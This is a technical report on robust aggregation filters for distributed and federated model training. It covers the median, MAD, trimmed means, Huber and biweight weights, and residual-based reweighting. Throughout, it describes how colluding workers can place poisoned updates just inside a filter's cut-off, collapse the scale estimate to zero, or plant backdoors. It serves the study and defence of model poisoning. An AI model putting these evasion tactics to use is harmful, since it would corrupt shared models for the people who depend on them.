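# Residual-based filtering of worker updates, and the bias a colluding minority can still cause

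## The aggregation problem and the colluding minority

Residual-based filtering is a defence for machine-learning systems in which many computers train one model together. Each computer, or worker, proposes a change to the model, and a central program averages the proposals. Because some workers may be faulty or hostile, the filter estimates where the middle of the proposals lies, measures each proposal's distance from it relative to the usual scatter, and discards or down-weights the distant ones. The technique comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. Its main weakness is that several workers acting together can shift the average with wrong proposals that are close enough to the middle to pass the filter.

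### One round of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers, step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter grows. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme in which a server begins each round by sending the current parameters to all n workers. Each worker estimates the gradient on its own sample of data and sends the estimate back. The server combines the n estimates into one, multiplies the result by a step size, subtracts it from the parameters and starts the next round. The server usually averages the estimates, which cancels some of the noise from each worker's small sample.

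Federated learning trains a model on data that should stay where it is, such as the text people type on their phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard procedure. The server sends the model to a random fraction of the phones. Each phone trains it for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more training examples. McMahan and colleagues mentioned phones that send corrupted updates but left that problem out of scope.

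In both versions, an update is the gradient or model change that a worker submits in one round. It is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter. The aggregator is the rule (or the server running it) that combines all the updates into one. In modern neural networks, d is typically above 2³⁰, or about a billion, according to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025).

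### Who accepts updates from strangers

In a data centre with a single owner, a hostile worker would imply a break-in. An attacker doesn't need to break in when the workers are people's phones, or when anyone can contribute hardware, as in some recent projects that train language models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who needed nobody's approval to join. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. In an average round, 24.4 submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs included, under a cap of 20.

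A validator program chose which worker updates to use, mainly by applying an update and checking whether the loss fell on small batches of data. The system then scaled the chosen updates relative to their median norm (an update's norm is its length as a vector), so that no oversized update could dominate, and averaged them. With 20 equal contributors, each accounts for 5% of the average. Scaling only addresses size, so the validator's scoring has to catch updates of normal length that point in a harmful direction.

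A second open run had even more turnover. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes 40 days of training for an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. There were 669 joins and 607 departures, or about 17 arrivals a day. A gatekeeper program verifies the software package of each machine that asks to join, but this gives only indirect assurance about the numbers the participant later sends.

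### What one worker can do to an average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single worker can make a plain average equal any value U. The worker adds up what the other n − 1 workers sent and submits n × U minus that sum. The total is then n × U, so the average is U. For example, if eight honest workers send single numbers that add up to 8, an adversary who controls a ninth worker can make the average −5 by sending −53, because (8 − 53) / 9 = −5.

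The same algebra works for any weighted sum in which the hostile worker's weight is not zero, so choosing different fixed weights in advance does not help. The server could set that worker's weight to zero, as Blanchard and colleagues noted, but it would first have to know which worker is hostile. A worker that cannot see the other updates cannot hit U exactly, but it can still move the average very far by sending enormous values. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging as both the most common aggregation policy and the most vulnerable one.

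### Colluders and what they know

Colluders are workers controlled by a single adversary. They may send anything and may coordinate with each other. Researchers call such workers Byzantine, a term they also use for machines that are merely broken.

Suppose a server, instead of averaging the workers' updates, picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule tolerates one hostile worker but fails against two who collude. The first sends an update so remote that it pulls the average of all the updates far away from the honest ones. The second sends that displaced average. Since the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the updates, the server picks the second colluder's update.

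Authors differ on how much they assume the colluders know. Blanchard and colleagues assume they know the server's rule and every other worker's update. *ProDiGy* (2025) makes the same assumption and calls it the strongest adversarial model. Lee and colleagues assume the adversary has limited computing time but knows everything the defender knows except the random numbers the defender draws. Other papers make weaker assumptions. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the colluders share information with one another and may know the task and the training procedure. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that they may know the current model.

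The assumption that colluders know all the honest updates may be close to the truth in some systems. Participants in Covenant-72B upload their updates to online storage whose location everyone on the network can see, and the validator has a test meant to discourage copying, which would be pointless if participants couldn't read each other's submissions. Where each worker has a private connection to the server, colluders can still estimate what honest updates look like by running the honest computation on their own data. Assuming full knowledge is also safe for a designer, because a limit on the damage that holds against colluders with full knowledge also holds against those who know less.

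The standard analysis does assume that the server is honest and that the colluders are a minority. *Compression Footprints* explains that any defence relying on the majority needs the second assumption, because if most workers are hostile, the server treats their behaviour as normal. The server need not know exactly how many colluders there are. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) added the assumption that the same workers are hostile in every round. They acknowledged that one adversary might pose as many workers (a Sybil attack) and suggested registering participants beforehand, perhaps with some identification. That remedy is hard to reconcile with open admission. Lidin and colleagues, for example, could count registered identifiers but not the people behind them.

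Lee and colleagues cited several studies in which attacks on federated learning succeeded with as few as 5% of participants malicious.

### Terms for the damage

The colluders' weight share, α, is the fraction of the total aggregation weight they hold before filtering. If all workers have equal weight, α is the fraction of workers who collude, so two colluders among ten have α = 0.2. McMahan and colleagues instead weight each worker by its number of examples, so α can differ from that fraction.

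Bias is the distance between the aggregator's output and the average of the honest updates. The raw number means little without a scale. A shift of 0.1 hardly matters if honest workers routinely differ by 5, and matters a great deal if they differ by 0.01. The natural unit is the honest spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the honest workers' updates in one coordinate or along a stated direction. Lee and colleagues express a guarantee in this form:

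bias ≤ β × (honest spread in the direction where it is largest)

The designer's job is to make β small. Touat and colleagues use a closely related condition, in which the squared bias is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. When each worker sends a single number, the two conditions are the same, with κ = β².

The breakdown point, a cruder measure, is the smallest share of colluders that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) explains that for the average of n values it is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For the median it is about 50%, and no sensible estimate can do better, because the good data have to be in the majority.

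A high breakdown point means that even a large fraction of bad data can't cause unlimited error, but the error can still be large. Karimireddy and colleagues made this criticism of classical robust statistics, where researchers aimed to keep the estimate bounded and gave much less attention to its accuracy. That accuracy matters in every round of model training.

### The median, the MAD and the normalised residual

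The median is the middle value in a sorted list, or the average of the middle two if the number of values is even. As long as more than half of the values are honest, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. With ten workers, four colluders who all send a billion occupy places seven to ten, and the median is still the average of the honest values in places five and six. If a fifth worker colludes, place six also holds a billion, and the median becomes the average of an honest value and a billion.

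The spread needs a robust estimate too, because one extreme value inflates the standard deviation as readily as it moves the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Its breakdown point is also about 50%.

An update's normalised residual is its distance from the robust centre (here the median) divided by the robust spread (here the MAD). The filter discards any update whose normalised residual exceeds a chosen cut-off, k.

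Rousseeuw and Hubert showed why the estimates of both center and spread have to be robust. They took five measurements of a length, all near 6.3, and misplaced a decimal point so that 6.31 became 63.1. The mean jumped from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value then lay only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below the usual cutoff of 2.5. The error had hidden itself by shifting the mean and inflating the standard deviation, an effect called masking. The median and MAD were 6.28 and 0.044 both before and after the error, and the wrong value's score based on them was 1277.5.

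### Ten updates, two of them hostile

The same arithmetic applies to an aggregator. Suppose ten workers with equal weights each send one number. Eight are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of exactly 1.0 and a spread of about 0.12. The other two collude and each send 10. The figures in this example were calculated for this report.

The plain average of the ten values is 2.8, so its bias is 1.8, about 15 times the honest spread. The median is 1.025, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The median distance from it is 0.1, so the MAD is 0.148 after the standard scaling by 1.4826.

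| Update | Distance from the median | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.225 | 1.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.075 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 (two workers) | 0.025 | 0.17 |
| 1.05 | 0.025 | 0.17 |
| 1.10 | 0.075 | 0.51 |
| 1.20 | 0.175 | 1.18 |
| 10.00 (two colluders) | 8.975 | 60.5 |

A cut-off of 3 removes both colluders and keeps all eight honest workers, so the average is 1.0 again and the bias is zero.

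A filter built on the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have kept all ten. The standard deviation of the full set is 3.80, so the colluders are only 1.90 standard deviations from the mean. If they sent a million instead of 10, the filter would still keep them, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to their distance from the mean and their score stays at 1.90.

The colluders affected even the robust estimates. Without them, the median would have been 1.0 and the MAD 0.111, so the two hostile updates shifted the median by 0.025 and increased the MAD by a third. Neither change matters when the colluders are 60 units out.

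But 10 was a poor choice, because colluders who know the rule, and who know or can guess the honest updates, can work out the median, the MAD and the cut-off before they submit anything. Karimireddy and colleagues described such attacks, in which hostile workers hide small changes within the natural noise of the honest updates. What happens to the average if the two colluders send a value that passes?

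## Choosing the centre and the scale

A hostile value passes the filter if its distance from the centre is at most k times the spread, so how far colluders can move their values undetected depends on how the designer estimates the centre and the spread. Poor estimates can also exclude honest workers. The numerical examples in this section were calculated for this report, and most reuse the eight honest updates between 0.8 and 1.2.

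### Masking: the ceiling on standard scores

Masking puts a hard limit on how many standard deviations from the mean any value can appear to lie, and the proof is short. Take n values, one of which lies a distance D from their mean. Distances from a mean cancel out, so the other n − 1 values must together lie D on the opposite side. Their squared distances have the smallest total when they share D equally, at D/(n − 1) each, and that total is D²/(n − 1). Adding D² for the outlier gives at least D² × n/(n − 1) for the whole set. The sample variance s² is the sum of squares divided by n − 1, so

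D/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n

With ten workers, no update can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that discards updates beyond three standard deviations can never discard anything. The rule needs at least 11 workers to have any effect. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example of five measurements, the value with a misplaced decimal point was only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, which is the maximum for five values.

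Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found this limit in data on disk drives. Scores calculated within groups of 14 disks stopped abruptly at 3.474, which is 13/√14, though the team that supplied the data blamed physical constraints. Chamness and Traylor proved that when m outliers share the same value, the limit drops to √((n − 1)(n − m)/(nm)). With ten workers, that is 1.90 for two colluders, 1.45 for three and 1.16 for four.

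More workers help only if the colluders' share falls. For a fixed share α, the ceiling never exceeds √((1 − α)/α), which equals 3 when α is 0.1. So if a tenth of the workers collude and all send the same value, a three-standard-deviation rule can't catch them even among a million workers. The formula also gives the number of workers a rule needs. For five outliers and a cut-off of 4 it is 86. (Chamness and Traylor print 55, but at 55 their own formula puts the ceiling at 3.13.)

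Researchers can measure masking by the average number of outliers a test misses. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) did this in simulations with 50 to 1,000 values. Two established tests missed very many outliers when these were concentrated just beyond the boundary.

### Swamping: when the filter flags honest updates

The opposite error is swamping, in which good values look like outliers. *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning* (Xu and Shu, 2024) describes how colluders can cause both errors at once. They drag the centre towards their own updates, so that honest updates on the far side fall outside the boundary and false ones fall inside it.

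Robust estimates reduce this risk but don't remove it. Suppose the two colluders in the ten-worker example both send 1.05, an ordinary value. The median is still 1.025, but five of the ten updates are now only 0.025 from it, and the MAD falls to 0.074, from 0.148 when the colluders sent 10. The honest update of 0.8 now has a normalised residual of 3.04, so a cut-off of 3 discards it. The remaining nine average 1.033, whereas all ten would have averaged 1.01, so the filter has more than tripled the bias.

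Chance alone also produces false alarms. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, calculated that the largest value in a normal sample lies at least three standard deviations above the true mean 5.3% of the time for samples of 40 and 12.6% of the time for samples of 100. They recommend a formal, conservative rule for discarding data and accept much looser rules for deciding what to investigate.

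### Robust centres

Robustness reduces precision, which statisticians express as efficiency. On normal data the median has 64% efficiency relative to the mean, so the median of 100 values is about as precise as the mean of 64. That figure appears in *A New 1.4GHz Radio Continuum Map of the Sky* (2013), an astronomical survey that used robust statistics to cope with interference from the Sun, the Moon and satellites. This loss matters less for a filter than for an aggregator that outputs the median itself, because the filter uses the median only to decide which updates to keep and then averages them.

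The geometric median extends the idea to updates with many coordinates. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. (The rule that two colluders defeated in Blanchard and colleagues' example used squared distances, which give remote points much more pull.) With a single coordinate it is the ordinary median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, cite a bound for it. If corrupted updates hold a share θ of the weight, below one half, the geometric median lies no further from any chosen reference point than

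2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) × (distance from that point to the farthest honest update)

The multiplier is 2.7 at θ = 0.2 and 6 at θ = 0.4. The bound can be loose because it depends on the farthest honest update rather than a typical one.

No simple formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to search for it. A nearly linear-time algorithm exists, but Pillutla and colleagues doubted it was practical and used a numerically stable version of a classic iterative method. Their system, in which the server sees only sums of updates, needs about three times as much communication as plain averaging.

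Fu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, replace the single middle value with a line. They argue that the median neglects under-represented data when workers hold different kinds of data. For each parameter, they sort the workers' values, plot each value against its rank, and fit a repeated-median line. To find the line's slope, they take the median of the slopes from each point to all the others, then the median of those medians. An update's residual is its vertical distance from the line.

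In the ten-worker example, with the colluders at 10, the fitted line is 0.8 + 0.05 × rank. The intercept is the median of what remains after subtracting the slope term, as in Raymaekers (2023), *robslopes*. All eight honest updates, including the extremes of 0.8 and 1.2, lie within 0.05 of the line, and the colluders lie about 8.7 above it. But colluders can exploit the slope by sending 1.25 and 1.30, which continue the line exactly and so have zero residuals. Against the median and MAD, the same values would score 1.52 and 1.85.

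The repeated-median slope has a 50% breakdown point. *Asymptotics of the Repeated Median Slope Estimator* (Hossjer, Rousseeuw and Croux) gives its efficiency on normal data as 40.5% and shows that the efficiency approaches this figure extremely slowly as the sample grows. *The Repeated Median Intercept Estimator* (Hossjer, Rousseeuw and Ruts, 1995) gives the intercept's efficiency as 63.7%. Both figures assume independent data points. Sorting the values breaks that assumption, so the figures are only a rough guide here.

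A 50% breakdown point does not guarantee a good aggregate either. Fu and colleagues tested the repeated median as the aggregator's output on a two-way classification of Amazon reviews, with ten participants. When four of them trained on flipped labels, accuracy fell to 9.62%, about as bad as plain averaging and so far below 50% that the model had learned the attackers' labels. The ordinary median kept accuracy at 91.17%. Their own algorithm uses the repeated-median line to measure residuals, which determine weights, and replaces parameters that lie too far from the line with values on it.

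### Robust scales

The MAD is the usual choice of scale. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) explains that its factor of 1.4826 is 1/0.6745, because half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre.

The interquartile range is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Rousseeuw and Hubert multiply it by 0.7413 to match the standard deviation. Its breakdown point is only 25%. In the ten-worker example, the scaled range is 0.22 with two colluders at 10. If a third colluder replaces the honest worker at 1.2, the upper quartile becomes 10, the scaled range rises to 6.75, and all three colluders pass the filter. The MAD stays at 0.148 after the same replacement.

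Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two alternatives, Sn and Qn, based on distances between pairs of values. Each value has a median distance to the others, and Sn is the median of those medians. Qn is roughly the first quartile of all pairwise distances. A constant scales each estimator to match the standard deviation. The table gives the approximate efficiency of each estimator on normal data. The 37% for the interquartile range comes from *Robust Variance Estimators (MAD, IQR-based)*, an online statistics text.

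| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Running time grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | 100% | n |
| Median | 50% | 64% | n |
| Geometric median | 50% | 64% with one coordinate | nearly n, by approximation |
| Repeated-median line | 50% | 40.5% (slope), 63.7% (intercept) | n log² n, or n² by brute force |
| Standard deviation | 1/n | 100% | n |
| MAD | 50% | 37% | n |
| Interquartile range | 25% | 37% | n |
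| Sn | 50% | 58% | n log n |
| Qn | 50% | 82% | n log n |

An inefficient scale estimate makes the cut-off vary more from round to round. The typical relative error of a scale estimate is roughly 1/√(2n × efficiency), which with 20 honest workers is 26% for the MAD and 17% for Qn. A nominal cut-off of 3 MADs will therefore often fall between 2.2 and 3.8 true standard deviations. Fu and colleagues multiply their scale by 1 + 5/(n − 1) to allow for small samples, which adds 56% with 10 workers and 5% with 100.

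Qn is the better estimator on these figures if the filter computes one number per worker. If it works coordinate by coordinate on a billion parameters, the extra computation becomes a real drawback, because a brute-force calculation with twenty workers would go through all 190 pairs of workers for every parameter.

Adding workers reduces the noise in the estimated scale, but colluders can still inflate it just as much if their share of the workers stays the same. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) proves that the MAD and interquartile range stay bounded under contamination but in general don't converge to the true spread as the data grow.

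### Weighted updates

If the server weights workers by their number of training examples, as McMahan and colleagues do, the centre and scale can take the same weights into account. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the updates by value and add up their weights from the bottom. The weighted median is the value at which the running total passes half of the total weight. (If the total lands exactly on half, average that value and the next.)
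2. Compute each update's distance from the weighted median.
3. Sort the distances, keeping each worker's weight attached, and again find where the running total passes half.
4. Multiply that distance by 1.4826. The result is the weighted MAD.

Suppose three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 with weights of 25, 35 and 20, while four colluders each send 5.0 with a weight of 5. The total weight is 100. The cumulative weight is 25 at 0.9 and 60 at 1.0, so the weighted median is 1.0. The weights by distance from this median are 35 at zero, 45 at 0.1 and 20 at 4.0. The cumulative weight passes 50 at a distance of 0.1, so the weighted MAD is 0.148 after the usual scaling by 1.4826, and each colluder's residual is 4.0 / 0.148, or about 27.

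An unweighted filter would fail here because four of the seven workers collude, which makes the ordinary median 5.0 and the honest workers the outliers. The weighted filter works because the colluders hold only 20% of the weight. If there were instead a single colluder with 60% of the weight, the weighted median would be that colluder's value, while the unweighted median would still lie within the range of the honest workers' values.

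### When the scale is zero

The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the values coincide. This is common when systems compress updates, either by sending only the largest entries and leaving the rest at zero (sparse updates) or by rounding every entry to one of a few levels (quantised updates). When the MAD is zero, any update that differs from the majority value has an infinite residual.

Colluders can create a majority by sending the same value as some of the honest workers. Suppose eight honest workers send rounded values, four 0s and four 1s, so that their average is 0.5. Two colluders send 1. Six of the ten values are now 1, so the median is 1, the MAD is zero, and the filter discards the four honest zeros. The output is 1.0, a bias of 0.5, whereas plain averaging would have given 0.6.

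In the logs, this failure appears as a scale of exactly zero, with infinite residuals for the minority and undefined ones (0/0) for the majority. In most programming languages, any comparison with an undefined value is false, so code that keeps updates with residuals of at most k will discard the majority too, while code that discards updates with residuals above k will keep the majority. Programmers often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The minority's residuals then run into the millions, and the filter still wrongly discards those updates, but without an error message.

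The best remedy is a minimum scale based on a known quantity, such as the rounding step. With a minimum of 1 in the example, the filter keeps all ten updates and the bias is 0.1. Sn and Qn don't help, because they are also zero when six of ten values coincide. The mean absolute deviation would not be zero, but a single colluder can make it as large as they like.

### Skewed honest updates

A symmetric cut-off assumes that honest updates are spread about equally on both sides of the centre. If they have a long tail on one side, the filter trims that tail and biases the average even without colluders. For example, if honest updates follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the median is 0.69 and the scaled MAD is 0.71, so a cut-off of 3 scaled MADs removes everything above 2.83. This removes 5.9% of honest updates, compared with about 0.3% for normal data,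 and lowers the average from 1 to 0.82, a bias of 0.18σ.

The log should include the sign of each residual, because the signs show the problem. When the data are skewed, almost all flagged residuals have the same sign, but they come from different workers in different rounds. Colluders pushing in one direction also produce flagged residuals of one sign, though usually from the same workers each round.

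Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a boxplot that adjusts its outlier limits using a robust measure of skewness. A simpler option is to compute a separate MAD for each side of the median. The astronomical survey recommends Sn for asymmetric data because Sn doesn't measure distances from a centre, but a filter with equal limits on both sides would still cut the longer tail. All these corrections are riskier when colluders are present, because a wider limit on the long side gives colluders more room there, and they can add to the apparent skew themselves.

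### Two honest groups

Honest workers may also fall into separate groups because their data differ. Suppose seven workers send values between 0.9 and 1.1, averaging 1.0, and three send 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. All ten are honest, and their average is 1.3. The median is 1.025 and the MAD is 0.11, so a cut-off of 3 discards the whole smaller group and outputs 1.0. If five workers instead send 1 and five send 2, the median is 1.5 and the MAD is 0.74, so the filter accepts anything from −0.7 to 3.7.

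*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared eight aggregation schemes and found that some failed on uneven data of this kind even when no worker was hostile.

In a log, an excluded minority group looks like a tight cluster of large residuals, separated from the rest by a gap and made up of the same workers every round. Careless colluders produce the same pattern, so telling the two apart takes outside information, such as the workers' regions or device types.

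Xu and Shu describe one remedy, Mini-FL, which groups workers by a feature such as IP address, timestamp or user ID. It filters updates within each group, then combines the surviving updates in proportion to group size. This protects honest minorities as long as colluders can't choose their group. If ten colluders among a hundred workers all join the same group of fifteen, they make up two thirds of it.

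## Discarding or down-weighting

Once each update has a normalised residual, r, the aggregator needs a rule that turns r into a weight, w(r). It then outputs the weighted average

Σ w(r) × update / Σ w(r)

A hard cut-off gives every update a weight of 1 or 0, while soft weights fall gradually as the residual r grows. The choice determines how much information from honest workers the filter loses and where colluders can place their updates to gain the most. Calculations without a named source were done for this report.

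### The hard cut-off and the fixed trim

If honest updates are normally distributed, a cut-off at k = 2 discards 4.6% of them and one at k = 3 discards 0.27%. With 100 honest workers, that is four or five updates per round at k = 2 and about one every four rounds at k = 3. These rates hold when the server knows the centre and spread exactly. With only 20 honest workers, the MAD is noisy enough that a nominal k = 3 cut-off typically discards between about 0.01% and 2.8% of honest updates.

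Filtering reduces precision more than discarding the same number of updates at random would. In large samples, the average left after filtering around the median at k = 2 is only as precise as a plain mean of 77% as many updates, or 97% as many at k = 3. This is because the median varies from round to round, and the window of accepted values moves with it, gaining values on one side and losing them on the other.

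A trimmed mean instead drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values in each coordinate. Trimming the same 4.6% of normal data reduces precision by only about 1%, because the server always removes equal numbers from each side. Trimming also needs no estimate of spread, so a MAD of zero doesn't affect it. If the server trims at least as many values from each end as there are colluders, any hostile value that remains lies between two honest ones.

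It is difficult to choose how many updates to trim. In the ten-worker example, where eight honest updates average 1.0 and two colluders send 10, trimming two values from each end gives 1.05. Trimming only one from each end leaves a colluder in and gives 2.15. If nobody colludes, the server still discards the same number of updates every round, all of them honest. A hard cut-off adapts to each round because it removes only the updates that lie too far out.

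Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, also requires an assumed number of colluders, f. It scores each update by its total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the update with the lowest score. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, estimate f from the data. For each update, they sort the squared distances to the others and discard any that are farther above the median than the smallest is below it. They then look for the point that best divides the remaining distances into a near group and a far group. Without the first step, extreme updates distort the division and make the estimate of f too low. Finally, the server averages the updates nearest to the lowest-scoring one.

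If colluders are a minority, the median can't exceed the largest honest value, but a colluder who sends a middling value can still supply the median. Yang and Imam therefore go too far when they justify the first step by arguing that the median must come from an honest worker.

### Soft weights and their pull

Statisticians developed soft weights for regression, where an outlier may be a genuine observation that deserves some influence. NCSS's *Robust Regression*, a software manual, gives the two standard formulas:

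- Huber's weight is 1 when r is below c, and c/r beyond it, with c = 1.345.
- Tukey's biweight is (1 − (r/c)²)² when r is below c, and 0 beyond it, with c = 4.685.

The GNU Scientific Library also uses 1.345 as the default constant for Huber's weight. SAS's *Weights for residuals in robust regression* (2022) also gives 4.685 as the default constant c for the biweight, and notes that the biweight excludes any observation whose scaled residual exceeds c in absolute value. According to R-Forge's *psi functions*, 4.685 gives 95% efficiency on normal data, and a direct calculation gives the same efficiency for Huber's 1.345.

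For a designer worried about colluders, the useful quantity is an update's pull, which is its weight times its residual. The output differs from the centre by the signed sum of the pulls, divided by the total weight and multiplied by the spread. In a plain average, the pull grows linearly with r, without limit. With a hard cut-off, it grows the same way up to k and then drops to zero. Huber's pull levels off at c. Tukey's rises to a peak and then returns smoothly to zero at c.

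For the biweight, r(1 − r²/c²)² peaks at r = c/√5, where its slope, (1 − r²/c²)(1 − 5r²/c²), first reaches zero. For c = 4.685, the peak is at about 2.1, less than halfway to the cut-off.

| Normalised residual | Pull, hard cut-off at 3 | Pull, Huber | Pull, biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.345 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.345 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.345 | 0.29 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 1.345 | 0.01 |
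| 10 | 0 | 1.345 | 0 |

A colluder therefore gains most at the very edge under a hard cut-off, but almost nothing there under the biweight. These pulls are calculated before the server divides by the total weight. That division moves the colluder's best position under the biweight only slightly, to about 2.2 when colluders hold 20% of the weight.

Colluders can cause almost the same maximum bias under the two soft rules, but they need to know more about the honest updates to do so under the biweight. In the ten-worker example, Huber's weights give an output of 1.053 whether the colluders send 10 or a million, so they can get the full effect without knowing anything about the honest updates. Under the biweight, sending 10 has no effect, and the output is 1.003. Colluders who know the centre and the spread can instead send 1.34, which has a residual of 2.1, and raise the output to 1.051. This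 is about half the bias they could cause at the edge of a hard cut-off of 3.

Huber's weight has the advantage of never excluding a worker completely, but this helps honest minorities only a little. If ten honest workers send updates, seven with values near 1 and three with values near 2, each of the three gets a weight of about 0.15. The output is about 1.06, compared with 1.0 under a hard cut-off, and is still far from the honest average of 1.3.

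### The geometric median as a weighted average

The geometric median looks like a different kind of rule, since its definition mentions no weights that depend on residuals. But it is also a weighted average. It is the point z that minimises Σ α‖z − u‖, where α is a worker's initial weight and u its update. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

Σ α(z − u)/‖z − u‖ = 0

Solving for the z in the numerator gives z = Σ βu / Σ β, with β = α/‖z − u‖, so each worker's weight is inversely proportional to its update's distance from z. Weight times distance is always α, so an update has the same pull on z however far away it lies. Huber's rule approaches this weighting as c shrinks towards zero.

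Since the weights depend on z itself, Pillutla and colleagues use an iterative method. It starts from a guess, weights each update by its inverse distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. They replace any distance below a floor (10⁻⁶ in their experiments) with the floor, which prevents division by zero when the guess equals an update. In the ten-worker example, starting from the plain average of 2.8, three passes give 1.53, 1.16 and 1.11. Any value from 1.0 to 1.05 is an exact answer. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes usually gave a good solution, and they allowed at most three in their experiments.

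In Pillutla and colleagues' system, the server sees only sums, so each device computes its own weight, and a colluder could report a false one. They exclude this case from their threat model by requiring even corrupted devices to follow the aggregation procedure. A server that can see individual updates avoids this problem by computing the weights itself.

### Residual-based reweighting, step by step

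Fu and colleagues first circulated their method in 2019. It combines a robustly fitted line, Huber-type weights and a correction for extreme values. With K workers, the server proceeds as follows.

1. For each parameter, fit the repeated-median line to the sorted values and take each value's residual from it.
2. Divide each residual by 1.48 times the median absolute residual, enlarged by the small-sample correction.
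3. Give the value a confidence of 1 if its normalised residual is below a threshold of about Z = λ√(2/K). Beyond that, the confidence is the threshold divided by the residual.
4. If the confidence is δ or less, set it to zero and replace the value with the height of the line at that rank.
5. Multiply each confidence by the standard deviation of all the workers' confidences for that parameter, and add up the results over all parameters. The total is the worker's single weight, which the server applies to its entire model.

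The third step applies Huber's weight with a threshold, Z, that depends on the number of workers. Fu and colleagues recommend λ = 2, which sets Z to 0.89 for ten workers and 0.28 for 100. With 100 workers, the median normalised residual is 0.64 by construction, which is above the threshold, so more than half of the values get less than full confidence even when every worker is honest.

The exact threshold is Z√(1 − h), where h is the value's leverage, a measure of how strongly a point's horizontal position lets it influence a fitted line. As printed, the formula for h measures rank from zero rather than from the middle. With ten workers, this makes the threshold for the highest value 14% lower than the threshold for the lowest, so the filter is slightly stricter on high values for no statistical reason.

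The fourth step exists because an extreme value can do damage even with a small weight, but it corrects only values very far from the line. Fu and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in their main experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At that setting, a value's normalised residual must reach about 28 to trigger the correction with 100 workers, and between 77 and 89 with ten. In the ten-worker example, the two colluders who send 10 have normalised residuals of about 76 and confidences just above 0.01, so the server does not correct their values.

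Fu and colleagues use the standard deviation in the fifth step because, if confidences were simply added, an attacker who alters only 10% of the parameters would keep about 90% of its confidence. Parameters on which confidences vary a lot are more likely to be under attack, so they get more weight.

### What the experiments tested

In the first group of experiments, attackers trained on false labels. On MNIST, 100 participants each held images of two digits, and up to ten of them relabelled 1s as 7s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, up to four of ten participants relabelled cats as dogs. With four attackers, the reweighting algorithm reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the median and 82.1% for plain averaging. With two attackers, it reached 86.7%, compared with 87.2% for the median. On the Amazon reviews with four attackers, it reached 91.4%, 0.2 points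 better than the median.

The backdoor experiments showed a much larger difference. Here the attacker wants the model to work normally except on images with a certain pattern in the corner, which it should classify as birds. One of ten participants poisoned its model in every round. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Aggregator | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.44% | 99.91% |
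| Median | 88.58% | 73.06% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.38% | 84.56% |
| Repeated median | 88.22% | 75.25% |
| Reweighting | 88.89% | 9.65% |

If a tenth of the test images are birds, a success rate near 10% is about what one would expect without a backdoor. When the attacker instead sent a single malicious update, multiplied by 100, the median and the trimmed mean stopped it too.

On MNIST with a small network, the median and the trimmed mean also held the repeated attack to about 10%. Both failed when Fu and colleagues switched to ResNet-18, the much larger network they had used for CIFAR-10. Fu and colleagues think this is because the other rules treat each parameter separately, while their own rule assesses each model as a whole and can detect a pattern spread over many parameters.

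The line itself seems to matter less. With nine attackers among 100 workers on MNIST, replacing it with an ordinary median lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 94.4%. A large δ did more harm. With λ = 1 and no attackers, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.2 cut accuracy from 94.4% to 84.8%, because the correction began to remove honest workers whose data were unusual.

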